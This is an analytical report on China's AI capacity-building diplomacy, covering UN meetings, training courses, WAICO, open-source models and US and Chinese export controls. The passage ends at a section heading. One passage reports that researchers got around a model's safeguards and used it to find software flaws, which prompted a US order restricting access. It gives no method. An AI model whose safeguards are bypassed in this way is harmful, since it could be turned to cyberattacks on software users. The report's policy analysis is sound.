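China and Zambia chaired the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building on 3 December 2024. In UN usage, a group of friends is an informal circle of states that meet to promote a theme, and it cannot take decisions for the UN. Representatives of more than 80 other countries came, including the United States, Britain and France, according to China Daily's *China-proposed group to boost AI cooperation*. Their attendance suggests that Western governments saw no reason to boycott the meeting, but it does not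 mean that they joined the group or agreed with its founders. The UN's description of the session, in UN Web TV's *The first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation*, presents it as a follow-up to both resolution 78/311 and China's national action plan.

The group met again in May 2025 and May 2026, both times with the participation of the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for Chinese scientific societies. The association co-sponsored the 2025 event, which drew over 100 representatives from more than 70 countries and international organisations, according to its *UN Hosts Meeting on AI Capacity-Building Cooperation, Co-sponsored by China and Zambia* (2025). In 2026 one of its senior officials spoke alongside the vice-minister Chen Jiachang and the UN's technology envoy, according to Fudan University's *Thematic Meeting of the Group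 of Friends on International Cooperation* (2026). Chinese science is therefore represented in capacity-building diplomacy, but by an institution close to the state rather than by researchers who sign in their own names.

A summary of the 2025 event on the United Nations (2025) website says AI "can serve as a global public good". Eight months earlier, the scientists who signed the Venice statement had applied the same term to AI safety, meaning protection from the technology that the hosts in New York wanted to share.

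It is unclear whether the Secretary-General ever delivered the report that the resolution requested. Two UN reports from July 2025 cover similar topics. The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) deals with funding, which the resolution had left open, but the request for it came from the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology that the Assembly adopted in September 2024. The United Nations' *Science, technology and innovation for sustainable development* (2025) went to the eightieth session, as the resolution had specified, and raises the idea of shared AI infrastructure modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, but it was written in response to a 2023 resolution. Since the Assembly had told the Secretary-General to use existing documents, he may have considered this enough.

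In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up two new bodies for AI, an Independent International Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the opening lines of that decision, it recalls both the American-led and the Chinese-led resolutions of 2024, and it again excludes military AI. The idea for the two bodies came from the Global Digital Compact, not from resolution 78/311. The panel's annual reports go to the Dialogue, which the UN scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, according to the trade and development site eTrade for all.

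Capacity-building has at least stayed on the agenda. Before the Geneva talks, a UN report warned that AI could widen the gap between countries unless governments agreed on a common framework, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The report deliberately made no policy recommendations, on the grounds that they would compromise its neutrality and make it harder for governments to accept.

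## What has China done to build AI capacity abroad?

So far China has mostly provided short training courses for foreign officials and free AI models that anyone can download. It has also founded WAICO and promised regional centres, a weather-warning system and wider access to computing power. Most of the promises date from July 2026, so it is early to judge them, and some are too vague to check.

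### The 2024 plan and the courses that followed

China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan of September 2024 sets five goals, which cover infrastructure, industrial uses of AI, skills, data and safety. *Remarks by Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu* (Ma, 2025) calls these goals "visions", which is fair, since China's own commitments are elsewhere in the plan. The easiest commitment to check is to hold ten workshops and seminars by the end of 2025. According to Geopolitechs, the president of Serbia, which later became a founding member of WAICO, attended the plan's launch.

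The courses have been small. China Daily (2025) reported 37 participants at one in Beijing, and CGAIG (2026), a centre at Fudan University that supported another in Shanghai, reported 21. About 20 people attended Harbin Institute of Technology's course on its Shenzhen campus and designed AI projects for industries in their own countries. They came from eight countries, including Russia, although the science ministry had asked for courses for developing countries.

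| Course | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University, Beijing, May 2025 | 6 days | 37 people from 35 countries |
| East China Normal University, Shanghai, October 2025 | not announced | officials from over 20 countries |
| Science ministry course, Shanghai, April 2026 | 15 days | 21 people from 12 countries |
| Harbin Institute of Technology, Shenzhen, 2026 | 15 days | about 20 people from 8 countries |
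| Peking University, Beijing, September 2026 | 6 days | not announced |

It is unclear whether China held the ten workshops on time. The foreign ministry numbers its workshops, and the one that opened at East China Normal University on 20 October, about ten weeks before the deadline, was only the third (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai*, 2025). The ministry is therefore very unlikely to have held ten by the deadline. But other ministries also train foreigners, and the plan did not say who had to organise the workshops. If the government counts the courses run by all its ministries, it may well have kept its promise.

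### The progress report of October 2026

China published a progress report on the plan at the Global Governance Forum, held from 23 to 25 October 2026 in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Nearly 400 people from more than 90 countries and international organisations attended, according to *Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026).

The day after the forum closed, the spokesman Guo Jiakun said the report reviewed two years of results, experience and "vivid" examples. In his full answer, as printed by China News Service, he gave no figures for courses, trainees, countries or projects. He said China had kept its word, but the only achievements he named were the UN resolution, the Group of Friends and the plan itself, all from 2024. He would probably have given totals if they were impressive.

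Guo did relay a standard from the report for judging such work, which treats access to technology as the starting point and independent development as the goal. Even a complete count of trainees would not show whether China has met this standard. One would also need to know how many trainees now build or run AI systems in their own countries, and whether they could continue without Chinese help.

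The state planning commission also publishes an annual collection of case studies of what China has done. The third edition came out in July 2026 and contains ten stories of cooperation, from a wider range of countries than before, according to Xinhua. The commission picked the stories as successes, so they show that some projects exist but not how many there are or how often they fail.

### What Xi promised in July 2026

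In *Full text*, Xi (2026) pledged that over the next five years China would offer the 5,000 training places, develop AI application centres with six regional groupings, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese AI-based weather-warning system.

The 5,000 places are spread over five years, or 1,000 a year. The Group of 77, the main negotiating bloc of developing countries at the UN, has a little over 130 members, so an equal share would let each country send seven or eight people a year, or about 38 in total. Each course would probably last a week or two if the new ones resemble the earlier ones. The health ministry in the earlier example might get one or two of its country's places. Its official would come home better able to choose a supplier, but would not have had time to learn to run a data centre.

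The pledge is still ambitious compared with what came before. With 20 to 37 people in each class, China would need 27 to 50 courses a year to fill 1,000 places. The first course began on 7 September 2026 at Peking University, less than two months after the speech. According to Xinhua, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that China held it to carry out Xi's promise as soon as possible. She also called it a "new session" of the ministry's existing workshop, so some of the 5,000 places may go to courses that China would have held anyway.

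The six groupings are the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (SCO) and BRICS. Many countries belong to more than one, so together the groupings have about 120 different members besides China, or roughly 20 for each centre. The Pacific island states belong to none of the six. Xi did not say what a centre would contain or who would pay for it. A centre with computers that members can use would be worth far more than one that only hosts conferences. The SCO centre already had a director in October 2026, Pan Jingyu, who spoke to Hu at the Xiong'an forum. That centre may be older than Xi's pledge.

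The promise about MAZU is easier to check because anyone can count the countries that use it, but Xi did not say how many already did. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, named MAZU as the kind of project that could bring results soon, according to CGAIG's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026).

### How the scale compares with the UN's

The UN plans to train 10,000 people, twice as many as Xi offered. The figures are not quite comparable, because a place on a residential course in Beijing costs more than one on an online course, and neither figure measures how much anyone learns. The UN is more open about its progress. Its page for the plan lists a deadline and status for each milestone, including those not yet started. China has no similar public list for its several promises.

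Funding is a problem for the UN, whereas China can pay for its courses from its own budget without persuading other donors first. A year after his report on voluntary funding, Secretary-General António Guterres said in Shanghai that the UN would soon propose a development fund for AI, and that more than 20 countries, including China, had joined a UN network for AI capacity-building. Both remarks are in an AI-generated summary from the Chinese business outlet Caixin Global (2026).

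Europeans are also helping to build AI capacity abroad, on a voluntary basis. *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (2026), from the German development ministry (BMZ), describes the first results of the Hamburg Declaration, a set of commitments on AI and development. The declaration's supporters have trained people in the Global South, released open-source models and data, and used AI in health, education and farming. China's programme offers much the same kinds of help, so it differs mainly in that a single government directs it.

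These efforts are tiny next to commercial spending. Gill said that global AI-related investment was approaching a trillion dollars in 2026, much of it for infrastructure. He wanted training and quick projects such as MAZU, but also wanted developing countries that have built data centres to share what they learned about budgets and suppliers. Such advice would cost little and could save a government from an expensive mistake.

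### The planning commission's eight actions

The planning commission's Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development came out on the day of Xi's speech. LexisNexis' *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight actions. The table adds details from CGAIG and Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), and lists what an outsider could check.

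| Action | What China proposes | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Easier data flows between countries, and secure shared "data spaces" in selected sectors | Whether a data space opens, and who may use it |
| Computing power | More inclusive computing services | Nothing specific |
| Open source | Wider sharing of open-source AI | Nothing specific |
| Use in industry and services | Closer cooperation on applying AI, and industrial platforms across borders | Whether a platform opens |
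| Talent | Joint training of digital specialists | Xi's 5,000 places, if they count towards this |
| Rules and standards | A mechanism for aligning technical standards | Whether it exists, and which countries take part |
| Safety | Open platforms for sharing good practice | Whether a platform opens |
| AI for good | Cooperation on research governance, and scientific public goods for the Global South | Nothing specific |

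None of these accounts of the plan includes a number, a deadline or a budget. For data, industry, standards and safety, outsiders could at least check whether a promised platform or mechanism appears, but China could keep its promise by launching a platform that few people use.

Computing power is the most serious gap. *分化的南方* ("A Divided South"), by Cai Cuihong and Guan Hang (2026), lists infrastructure first among the things that hold developing countries back in AI. They write in the section heading that computing power and chips determine who can enter the field. Both work at Fudan, so the diagnosis is Chinese as well as foreign. The commission promises "more inclusive" computing services, but a health ministry without a data centre would want to know how many hours it would get, on how many chips, and at what price.

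The details may come later, through WAICO. Trivium China's *New Action Plan details China’s Global South AI push* (2026) notes that the plan does not name WAICO, but calls the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list". If Trivium is right, WAICO's members will have some say in how China carries out the eight actions.

### What WAICO is

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and for a year no country formally announced that it would join. Then 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), WAICO will promote international cooperation on AI and its global governance. Cooperation might involve training engineers or sharing models, whereas governance would involve trying to agree on rules. It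 is unclear from the official summaries which will take priority.

TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), citing Reuters, lists as founding members Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries including Ethiopia and Cameroon, and 12 Asian countries including Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos. That makes 28, and China is presumably the 29th.

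The United States, Britain, Canada and all members of the European Union did not sign up to WAICO, and neither did many developing countries, including Mexico, Argentina and more than 40 African states. WAICO started with about a fifth as many countries as the 143 that had sponsored China's UN resolution two years earlier. Joining an organisation can bring fees and obligations that sponsoring a resolution does not, and some governments may be waiting to see what WAICO does.

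Those fees and obligations are still unclear. In its account of the signing, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the organisation's purposes and seat but not its organs, voting rules or budget. The ministry also doesn't say whether signatories must ratify the agreement before it takes effect, as is usual with treaties of this kind. These details matter because the biggest contributor to an organisation often has the most influence over its staff and programme. If China pays for nearly everything and the secretariat is in Shanghai, other members may find it hard to refuse what China wants, even if each has one vote.

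WAICO is outside the UN system, according to Caixin Global. It therefore does not answer to the General Assembly, and China did not need American consent to create it. The foreign ministry says WAICO follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Guterres attended the signing. In 2024 China asked the UN to play the central role in development cooperation, but it has now built a separate body for much the same work.

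In late October 2026 Guo was still inviting more countries to join, but Xinhua's report of his remarks names no new member.

### What recipient governments want

At the Shanghai conference, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said that WAICO had immense potential, and Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia credited China's initiatives with strengthening AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). This praise is weak evidence that China's help works, because guests tend to be polite about their host and Xinhua, the state news agency, chose what to quote.

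Their requests are more informative. Tokayev offered to host a Central Asian office of WAICO and proposed a "digital bridge" with China, according to Caixin Global. He clearly hoped for investment and status. Hun Manet asked for practical results, such as broader access to advanced models and computing power for developing countries. Thai Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul, concerned about online fraud and human trafficking, welcomed Chinese participation in a Thai platform for sharing intelligence on these crimes.

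Xi's three pledges only partly meet these requests. A Cambodian official can apply for a training place, and Cambodia may benefit from the ASEAN centre, but Xi did not promise anyone computing power.

Two other ministers in Shanghai spoke mainly about having a say in global governance. Minette Libom Li Likeng of Cameroon said that it must not marginalise developing countries and should be "genuinely multilateral". Eranga Weeraratne of Sri Lanka wanted rules that narrow the gap between North and South. A seat in WAICO gives a country like Cameroon some of what its minister asked for, at least among members, but it has no effect on the decisions of American companies or the European Union.

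An unnamed Asian diplomat told Reuters that China had made inroads in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries", according to TNW. The diplomat thought the policy was winning China influence but did not say whether it was building any capacity.

### Free models and the fear of dependence

China's largest contribution may be the open-source models that companies such as Alibaba release, rather than anything a ministry delivers. Economic Daily, a state newspaper, reported in November 2026 that Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion downloads. Alibaba's Qwen family, with over 470 open models, accounted for more than 4 billion. The newspaper also says Qwen is helping developers in Africa and Latin America work in local languages, but it names no project. Downloads are a poor guide to use, since one developer or automated system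 can download the same model many times.

Free models fit the Chinese government's description of AI as an international public good. Guterres has praised China's open-source work as valuable for the world. At the Xiong'an forum, Pan argued that cheap Chinese models challenge the dominance of a few technology giants and let poorer countries skip stages of development. Pan runs a Chinese government-backed centre and could be expected to say so, but the basic point is sound, since a university in Ghana that cannot afford an American company's best model can download a Chinese one and adapt it.

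Kendra Schaefer thinks China also has a commercial and political motive. In the DigiChina forum, she called the popularity of Chinese open-source tools "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack". A stack is the set of chips, cloud services, models and applications that work together. She sees WAICO as a way to push the Global South onto China's stack, and as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies.

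How dependent a country becomes on Chinese suppliers would vary a lot with what it adopts. If a health ministry downloads a Chinese model and runs it on its own computers, the developer cannot take the model back, and the ministry needs the developer only for new versions. If the ministry rents the model through a Chinese company's cloud service, the company can raise the price, change the model or end the service, and patients' data may pass through the company's machines. If it buys an entire Chinese data centre, it will probably need Chinese parts and engineers for years.

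The free download is therefore the least binding part of what China offers. But the ministry has no computers of its own, so it would struggle to take the download and refuse the rest. The countries that most need the help would be the most at risk of becoming dependent on China, whereas Brazil or Indonesia could use Chinese models and keep much of their control.

Relying on Chinese companies is arguably better than the alternative. A ministry that rents an American model depends on an American company in the same way, and a second supplier gives it some bargaining power. Schaefer herself says that there are few cheap, open American alternatives and that many developing countries cannot afford the best American models. If Chinese companies left the market, those countries would have less AI, though they would also be less dependent.

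Chinese companies could also stop releasing free models. Schaefer points out that the best models are expensive to train, so companies may start to keep them private and charge for them. Countries that had built services on free models would then have to pay or fall behind. In his July speech Xi again encouraged open source, which suggests the government wants the releases to continue for now, but he did not promise to fund them.

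People on several sides of the debate agree that poorer countries should do more than consume AI. The United Nations warned in its 2025 financing report that countries without AI capacity could end up only consuming technology designed by others or supplying resources for it. Anutin said that emerging economies must contribute to AI as well as use it. Speaking in Shanghai, Houlin Zhao, the Chinese former head of the UN's telecommunications agency, said much the same about developing countries and called for more investment in electricity, broadband and cloud computing. The researcher Zeng Yi told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2026 that even countries with little computing power should set up ways to assess AI risks and use international cooperation to train their own people. A ministry with trained staff could test a Chinese model before using it in its clinics.

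Johanna Costigan, writing in the DigiChina forum, worries instead that China would put its political preferences ahead of its promises of equality and diversity. Her example is Taiwan, which is training a language model on its own data, partly to depend less on Chinese models. She finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that. Taiwan is an extreme case because Beijing claims it as its own territory, so we can infer little from it about how China would treat Cameroon. But a government that relies on Chinese cloud services would have reason to hesitate before offending China over Taiwan.

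Some critics go further and regard WAICO as a bloc of its own. Chinese scholars are aware of this suspicion. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), a podcast from CISS at Tsinghua University, has a segment on whether Americans see WAICO as a geopolitical instrument or a public good. A technology bloc restricts outsiders, and there is no sign so far that WAICO does. China keeps inviting others to join, and members such as Brazil and Indonesia remain free to buy American technology. This could change if members adopted technical standards that only Chinese products met, which would keep out other suppliers without a formal ban.

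On the present evidence, the public-good and market readings are both right. Alibaba can give away a model that a Ghanaian university needs and still hope to sell cloud services in Ghana later. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, says that open source is the only way to spread AI widely, and Alibaba has a commercial reason to want that because it sells computing. Schaefer finds WAICO's offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations, few of which did well, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before concluding that it is gaining ground.

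## Why does China oppose export controls and technology blocs, and is it consistent?

Chinese officials argue that American controls on chips and AI models widen the gap between countries, disrupt supply chains and make one country safer at the expense of others. The argument has some force, especially on behalf of third countries that the controls also affect. But China restricts exports too, often for the same stated reasons, so its officials can consistently object to how the United States uses export controls, but not to export controls as such.

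### The clause of 2023

The Global AI Governance Initiative states China's objection in the same proposal as the equal right to develop AI. In the English version from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

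The Initiative's words about exclusive groups rule out only clubs of like-minded countries that exist to hold others back. The week before Xi announced the Initiative, the United States and Singapore made their AI governance frameworks compatible, as International Business Times reported, and this did not obstruct any other country. But if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to withhold chipmaking machines from China, they would plainly be the kind of group the Initiative opposes.

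"Unilateral coercive measures" is a UN term for economic pressure that a state applies without authority from the Security Council. The term fits sanctions better than export controls. Coercion normally means threatening someone until they do what you want, whereas a government that blocks the sale of a chip may only want to keep the buyer from having it.

On 17 October 2023, the day before Xi announced the Initiative, the United States tightened its chip export rules to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese officials are very unlikely to have written the clause in a day, and their 2022 position paper already opposed malicious obstruction of other countries' technology. They were objecting to a policy that was already a year old, and the new rule was a good example of what they opposed.

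### What Washington has restricted

The United States imposed its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022. Exporters needed a licence to send high-end chips to China, and the Commerce Department's default was to refuse it, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

Since then the controls have expanded and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration added worldwide licence requirements. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would withdraw them. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* notes that the administration had not formally done so when it next changed the chip rules, in January 2026.

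The US Commerce Department made a concession in January 2026 when it began judging applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. It still bans sales of the most advanced chips. A month earlier, Trump had announced that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent payment, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026).

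In November 2026 the department tightened the rules again, this time on remote access. A Chinese company that could not buy American chips could still rent time on them in a foreign data centre. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify their end users. Chip exporters also need additional licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that buyers will pass the chips on. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) adds that some senators want to compel allies such as Japan and the Netherlands to match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. This suggests that those allies do not fully match them voluntarily.

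The United States also leads Pax Silica, a framework from late 2025 that promotes cooperation on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. In *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that WAICO can be seen as China's answer to Pax Silica. Pax Silica would become an exclusive group in the sense of the 2023 clause if its members agreed to cut China off, but cooperation on supply chains does not in itself make it one. Critics suspect that WAICO is an exclusive group too, and the same test applies to it.

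### The order on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched days earlier. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It called the order disproportionate, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (2026).

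The government was worried about cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and could use the model to find flaws in software, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The department lifted the order on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 then became widely available, but Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to a select group of American organisations that the government had approved. Foreign users therefore regained only the weaker model for the time being.

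This episode both supports and weakens the Chinese case. One government decided for the whole world who could use a model, and its order affected a Brazilian bank as much as a Chinese laboratory. But the order responded to a specific danger of the kind covered by the Initiative's call for joint action against malicious use. Four months later, the Chinese government cited AI systems that write malicious software as a reason for its own controls.

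### From monopoly to national security

Premier Li Qiang made China's argument in economic terms in Shanghai in July 2025. Parwaz Radio's *China’s Premier takes aim at AI ‘Monopoly’ as US effort quickens*, a repost of a Bloomberg report, quotes him as saying that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an "exclusive game". He said that a few countries and companies held the key resources for AI, but did not name the United States. He admitted that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck, so he was speaking for China's needs as well as those of poorer countries. Because he blamed companies as well as governments, his warning also covers American developers who keep their best models private. This fits his promise in the same speech to promote open-source AI.

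A year later, Xi made the argument about security. In *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he asks countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He also opposes putting one country's security above that of others. Both objections are in his point about risk, directly after a call to keep AI under human control, so he was presenting the American controls as a threat to security and not only as a trade dispute. By objecting to overstretching the concept, rather than to using it, Xi implicitly accepted that national security justifies some limits on AI, though he did not explain which.

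China's Ministry of Commerce had already made this complaint, in the same words, about an American blacklist in its October 2025 *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Adding Multiple Chinese Entities*. According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry used those words again about the November 2026 rule, which he called economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" (applying one country's law to people and companies in another).

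Put together, the official argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A few countries and companies hold most of what AI requires, and export controls stop others from catching up.
2. AI supply chains cross many borders, so one government's controls harm companies in countries that have no part in the dispute.
3. The controls make one country more secure by making others less so.
4. No country may pursue its own security in that way.
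5. Therefore, governments should not use unilateral controls or exclusive groups, and should agree on common rules instead.

Officials rarely spell out the fourth step, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The Initiative comes close to stating it in the preamble, which asks countries to commit to "common" and "cooperative" security.

The claim about catching up is clearly true of China, which the controls are meant to hold back. It is less true of the developing countries China speaks for. The health ministry in the earlier example mainly lacks money, and it might even find chips slightly easier to buy while China cannot get them. But Chinese companies with more chips could probably offer it better free models.

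The November 2026 rule strengthens China's claim. Brazil and Indonesia, both founding members of WAICO, now face extra licensing because of what some buyers might do with the chips. A Brazilian company that wants to build a data centre for local hospitals may have to wait longer for its chips, although it has done nothing wrong. This also supports the claim about supply chains. Malaysia's government said it would not let anyone use the country to evade export controls, but it was also investigating whether companies had re-exported chips in ways that Malaysian law permits.

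### The case for the controls

The oldest American reason for restricting chip sales is military. News Sniffer's *China calls for global AI cooperation* explains that Washington fears the chips could strengthen China's armed forces. A company can use the same chip to train a translation model or a system that selects targets, and the seller cannot see which after delivery. Military use is therefore easiest to stop at the sale, although blocking sales also stops many harmless uses.

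Guo replies that the United States is interfering with normal trade and suppressing China's high-tech industries. John Moolenaar, who chairs a congressional committee on China, gave this some support when he praised the November rule. He said it would protect America's lead in AI as well as keep chips out of "ill-intentioned hands", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). A commercial lead is not in itself a matter of national security. An American official could answer that AI is so general that the country leading in commercial uses will probably lead in military ones too. That may well be right, but the same argument would justify controls on almost anything useful, which is what Xi means by overstretching.

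Another argument is that a lead gives a developer time for safety. A developer that is a year ahead can spend several months testing a dangerous model with less worry about losing its place than one that is a week ahead. The events of June 2026 fit this argument. The American government held up Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to temporarily limit a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to approved customers. Both steps would have been harder with a Chinese competitor about to overtake.

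But a lead only helps safety if the leader uses it to improve safety, and the chip rules do not require any American company to do that. Moolenaar's statement does not mention safety. The controls might also make Chinese developers hurry, or make their government less willing to share information about accidents. So far they have not prevented the AI safety talks of September 2026 or an agreement to keep humans in charge of nuclear-weapons decisions. If safety is the aim, a restriction that applied to every developer, such as making market access depend on safety, as the scientists propose, would be harder to dismiss as containment.

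Controls are also useful in negotiations because a government can offer to lift them. In autumn 2025 the United States extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, affecting thousands of Chinese businesses. It suspended the extension for a year from 10 November 2025, according to GMT8 Press' *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). China suspended some of its own new controls as part of the same truce.

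This bargaining makes the security argument less convincing. If a chip would help an enemy's army, a 25 percent payment does not make it safer to sell. The department does attach security conditions to H200 sales, however, and the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. In November 2026 Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on a company suspected of diverting chips to China, to avoid upsetting relations with Beijing. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate* accuses the United States of "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade, and on the evidence of the past two years that accusation is correct.

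### What the controls have done to Chinese computing

The controls have reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers, though it is hard to say by how much. In October 2026, Reuters judged that they had so far helped to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, while Chinese rivals were finding workarounds (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026). One workaround was to rent computing power abroad. Megaspeed, the Singapore-based company suspected of diverting chips to China, provides Chinese customers with computing power from American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Chinese companies would have less reason to rent abroad if they could get enough good chips at home.

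The controls have also encouraged China to make its own chips and computers. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, Huawei exhibited a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. The same week, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-source model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot said would make it the largest open-source model in the world. Chinese companies can still build very large models, but a parameter count is a poor guide to how much computing a company used to train a model or how many customers it can serve.

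Part of the remaining chip shortage may be China's own choice. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that when the United States eased its rules on the H200, the White House adviser David Sacks said China was "rejecting" the chip. If Sacks was right, Beijing preferred to protect its own chipmakers. That would be a reasonable precaution against a supplier that has cut China off before, but China could not then blame the United States for all of its shortage.

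### Rare earths and blacklists

China's best-known export controls are on rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. China refines more than 90 percent of the world's supply. Since April 2025 it has required exporters to get a licence for each shipment of seven of these metals, including two critical for the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles.

In October 2025 China announced much broader controls, which added five more elements and covered foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States has long claimed this kind of reach over chips. China suspended the October measures for a year after trade talks with Washington. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth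 controls until January* (2026). The April licences remain in force.

China's Ministry of Commerce defended the October controls with arguments that an American official could also make. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on China’s Recent Economic and Trade Policies and Measures* (2025), the spokesperson said that rare earths have important military uses and that China was protecting world peace. The controls were "not export bans", because the government would license all compliant exports for civilian use. The spokesperson accused the United States of a double standard for objecting, since the American control list has over 3,000 items and China's has about 900.

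The assurance about civilian exports is a real difference, since the United States refuses to sell its best chips to China even for civilian use. The comparison of lists is a much weaker argument, because a government can do more harm by restricting one item that nobody else can supply than by restricting a thousand that are available elsewhere.

A defender of China could say that these controls were a response to American ones. A government that dislikes tariffs may still impose one to persuade another government to drop its own, and the October measures came just after a run of new American restrictions. The truce, in which both governments suspended measures together, fits this defence. But the ministry defended the controls somewhat differently, as a normal step in improving China's own legal system, which would be a reason to keep them even if the United States lifted all of its controls.

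Some Chinese controls also single out particular countries, which Chinese officials call discrimination when the United States does it. In February 2026 China restricted exports to 20 Japanese organisations and put another 20 on a watch list, citing Japan's "remilitarization" (China's Ministry of Commerce, *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on Relevant Export Control Measures Targeting Japan*, 2026). In June it restricted exports to ten American organisations, partly in retaliation for a US list of "Chinese military companies". It also has controls on critical minerals bound for the United States, which it has suspended until 27 January 2027 (Open Magazine, *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027*, 2026).

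### The draft controls on AI

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, of which 23 involve AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. It asked for public comments until 15 November, but exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately. The table combines details from AsiaOne and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

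| Proposed treatment | AI technology |
|---|---|
| Ban on export | Core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data; agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work |
| Restriction on export | Designs for some advanced AI chips; AI information processing; voice recognition that identifies speakers |
| Simpler licensing | Open-source exports; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
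| No control | Use through websites, apps and programming interfaces; technology already public through open-source releases or papers |

Much of this is easy to defend. Hardly any government would let a company export an AI agent that helps run its defence ministry. The commerce ministry says that the draft targets no country, that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, and that one aim is to prevent misuse. The controls would apply to all destinations, so they would not create an exclusive group.

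The solar technologies are harder to reconcile with Xi's speech. The draft would ban exports of technology for perovskite solar cells, a promising new type in which Chinese companies lead. Global Times presented the whole list as a "necessary step" for national security, but if national security covers solar cells, China is overstretching the concept too. An unnamed solar executive was more candid, telling the newspaper that China would share mature technologies and protect advanced ones. This is normal industrial policy, but it is also close to Moolenaar's argument for protecting America's lead.

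Equal treatment does not help poorer countries much either. The health ministry in the example could keep using a Chinese model through a website or a programming interface. But if it wanted a Chinese company to install a model containing restricted technology on computers in its own country, the company would need permission from Beijing. The draft therefore puts the fewest limits on remote access, the arrangement that makes the ministry most dependent on the supplier. Open-source models would largely avoid this problem, as long as Chinese companies keep releasing them.

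It is unclear whether China applies its opposition to export controls to its own AI models. Reuters reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had discussed limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Trivium China described Beijing as moving to restrict the spread of its open models abroad, just as Washington was moving to restrict their entry to the United States. In the same month, Xi asked the world to encourage open source. The talks may not lead to restrictions, and the October draft treats open-source exports leniently. But some of the models under discussion were unreleased, and the exemption for technology that is already public would not cover those.

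## What do the scientists' statements say about development, access and trade?

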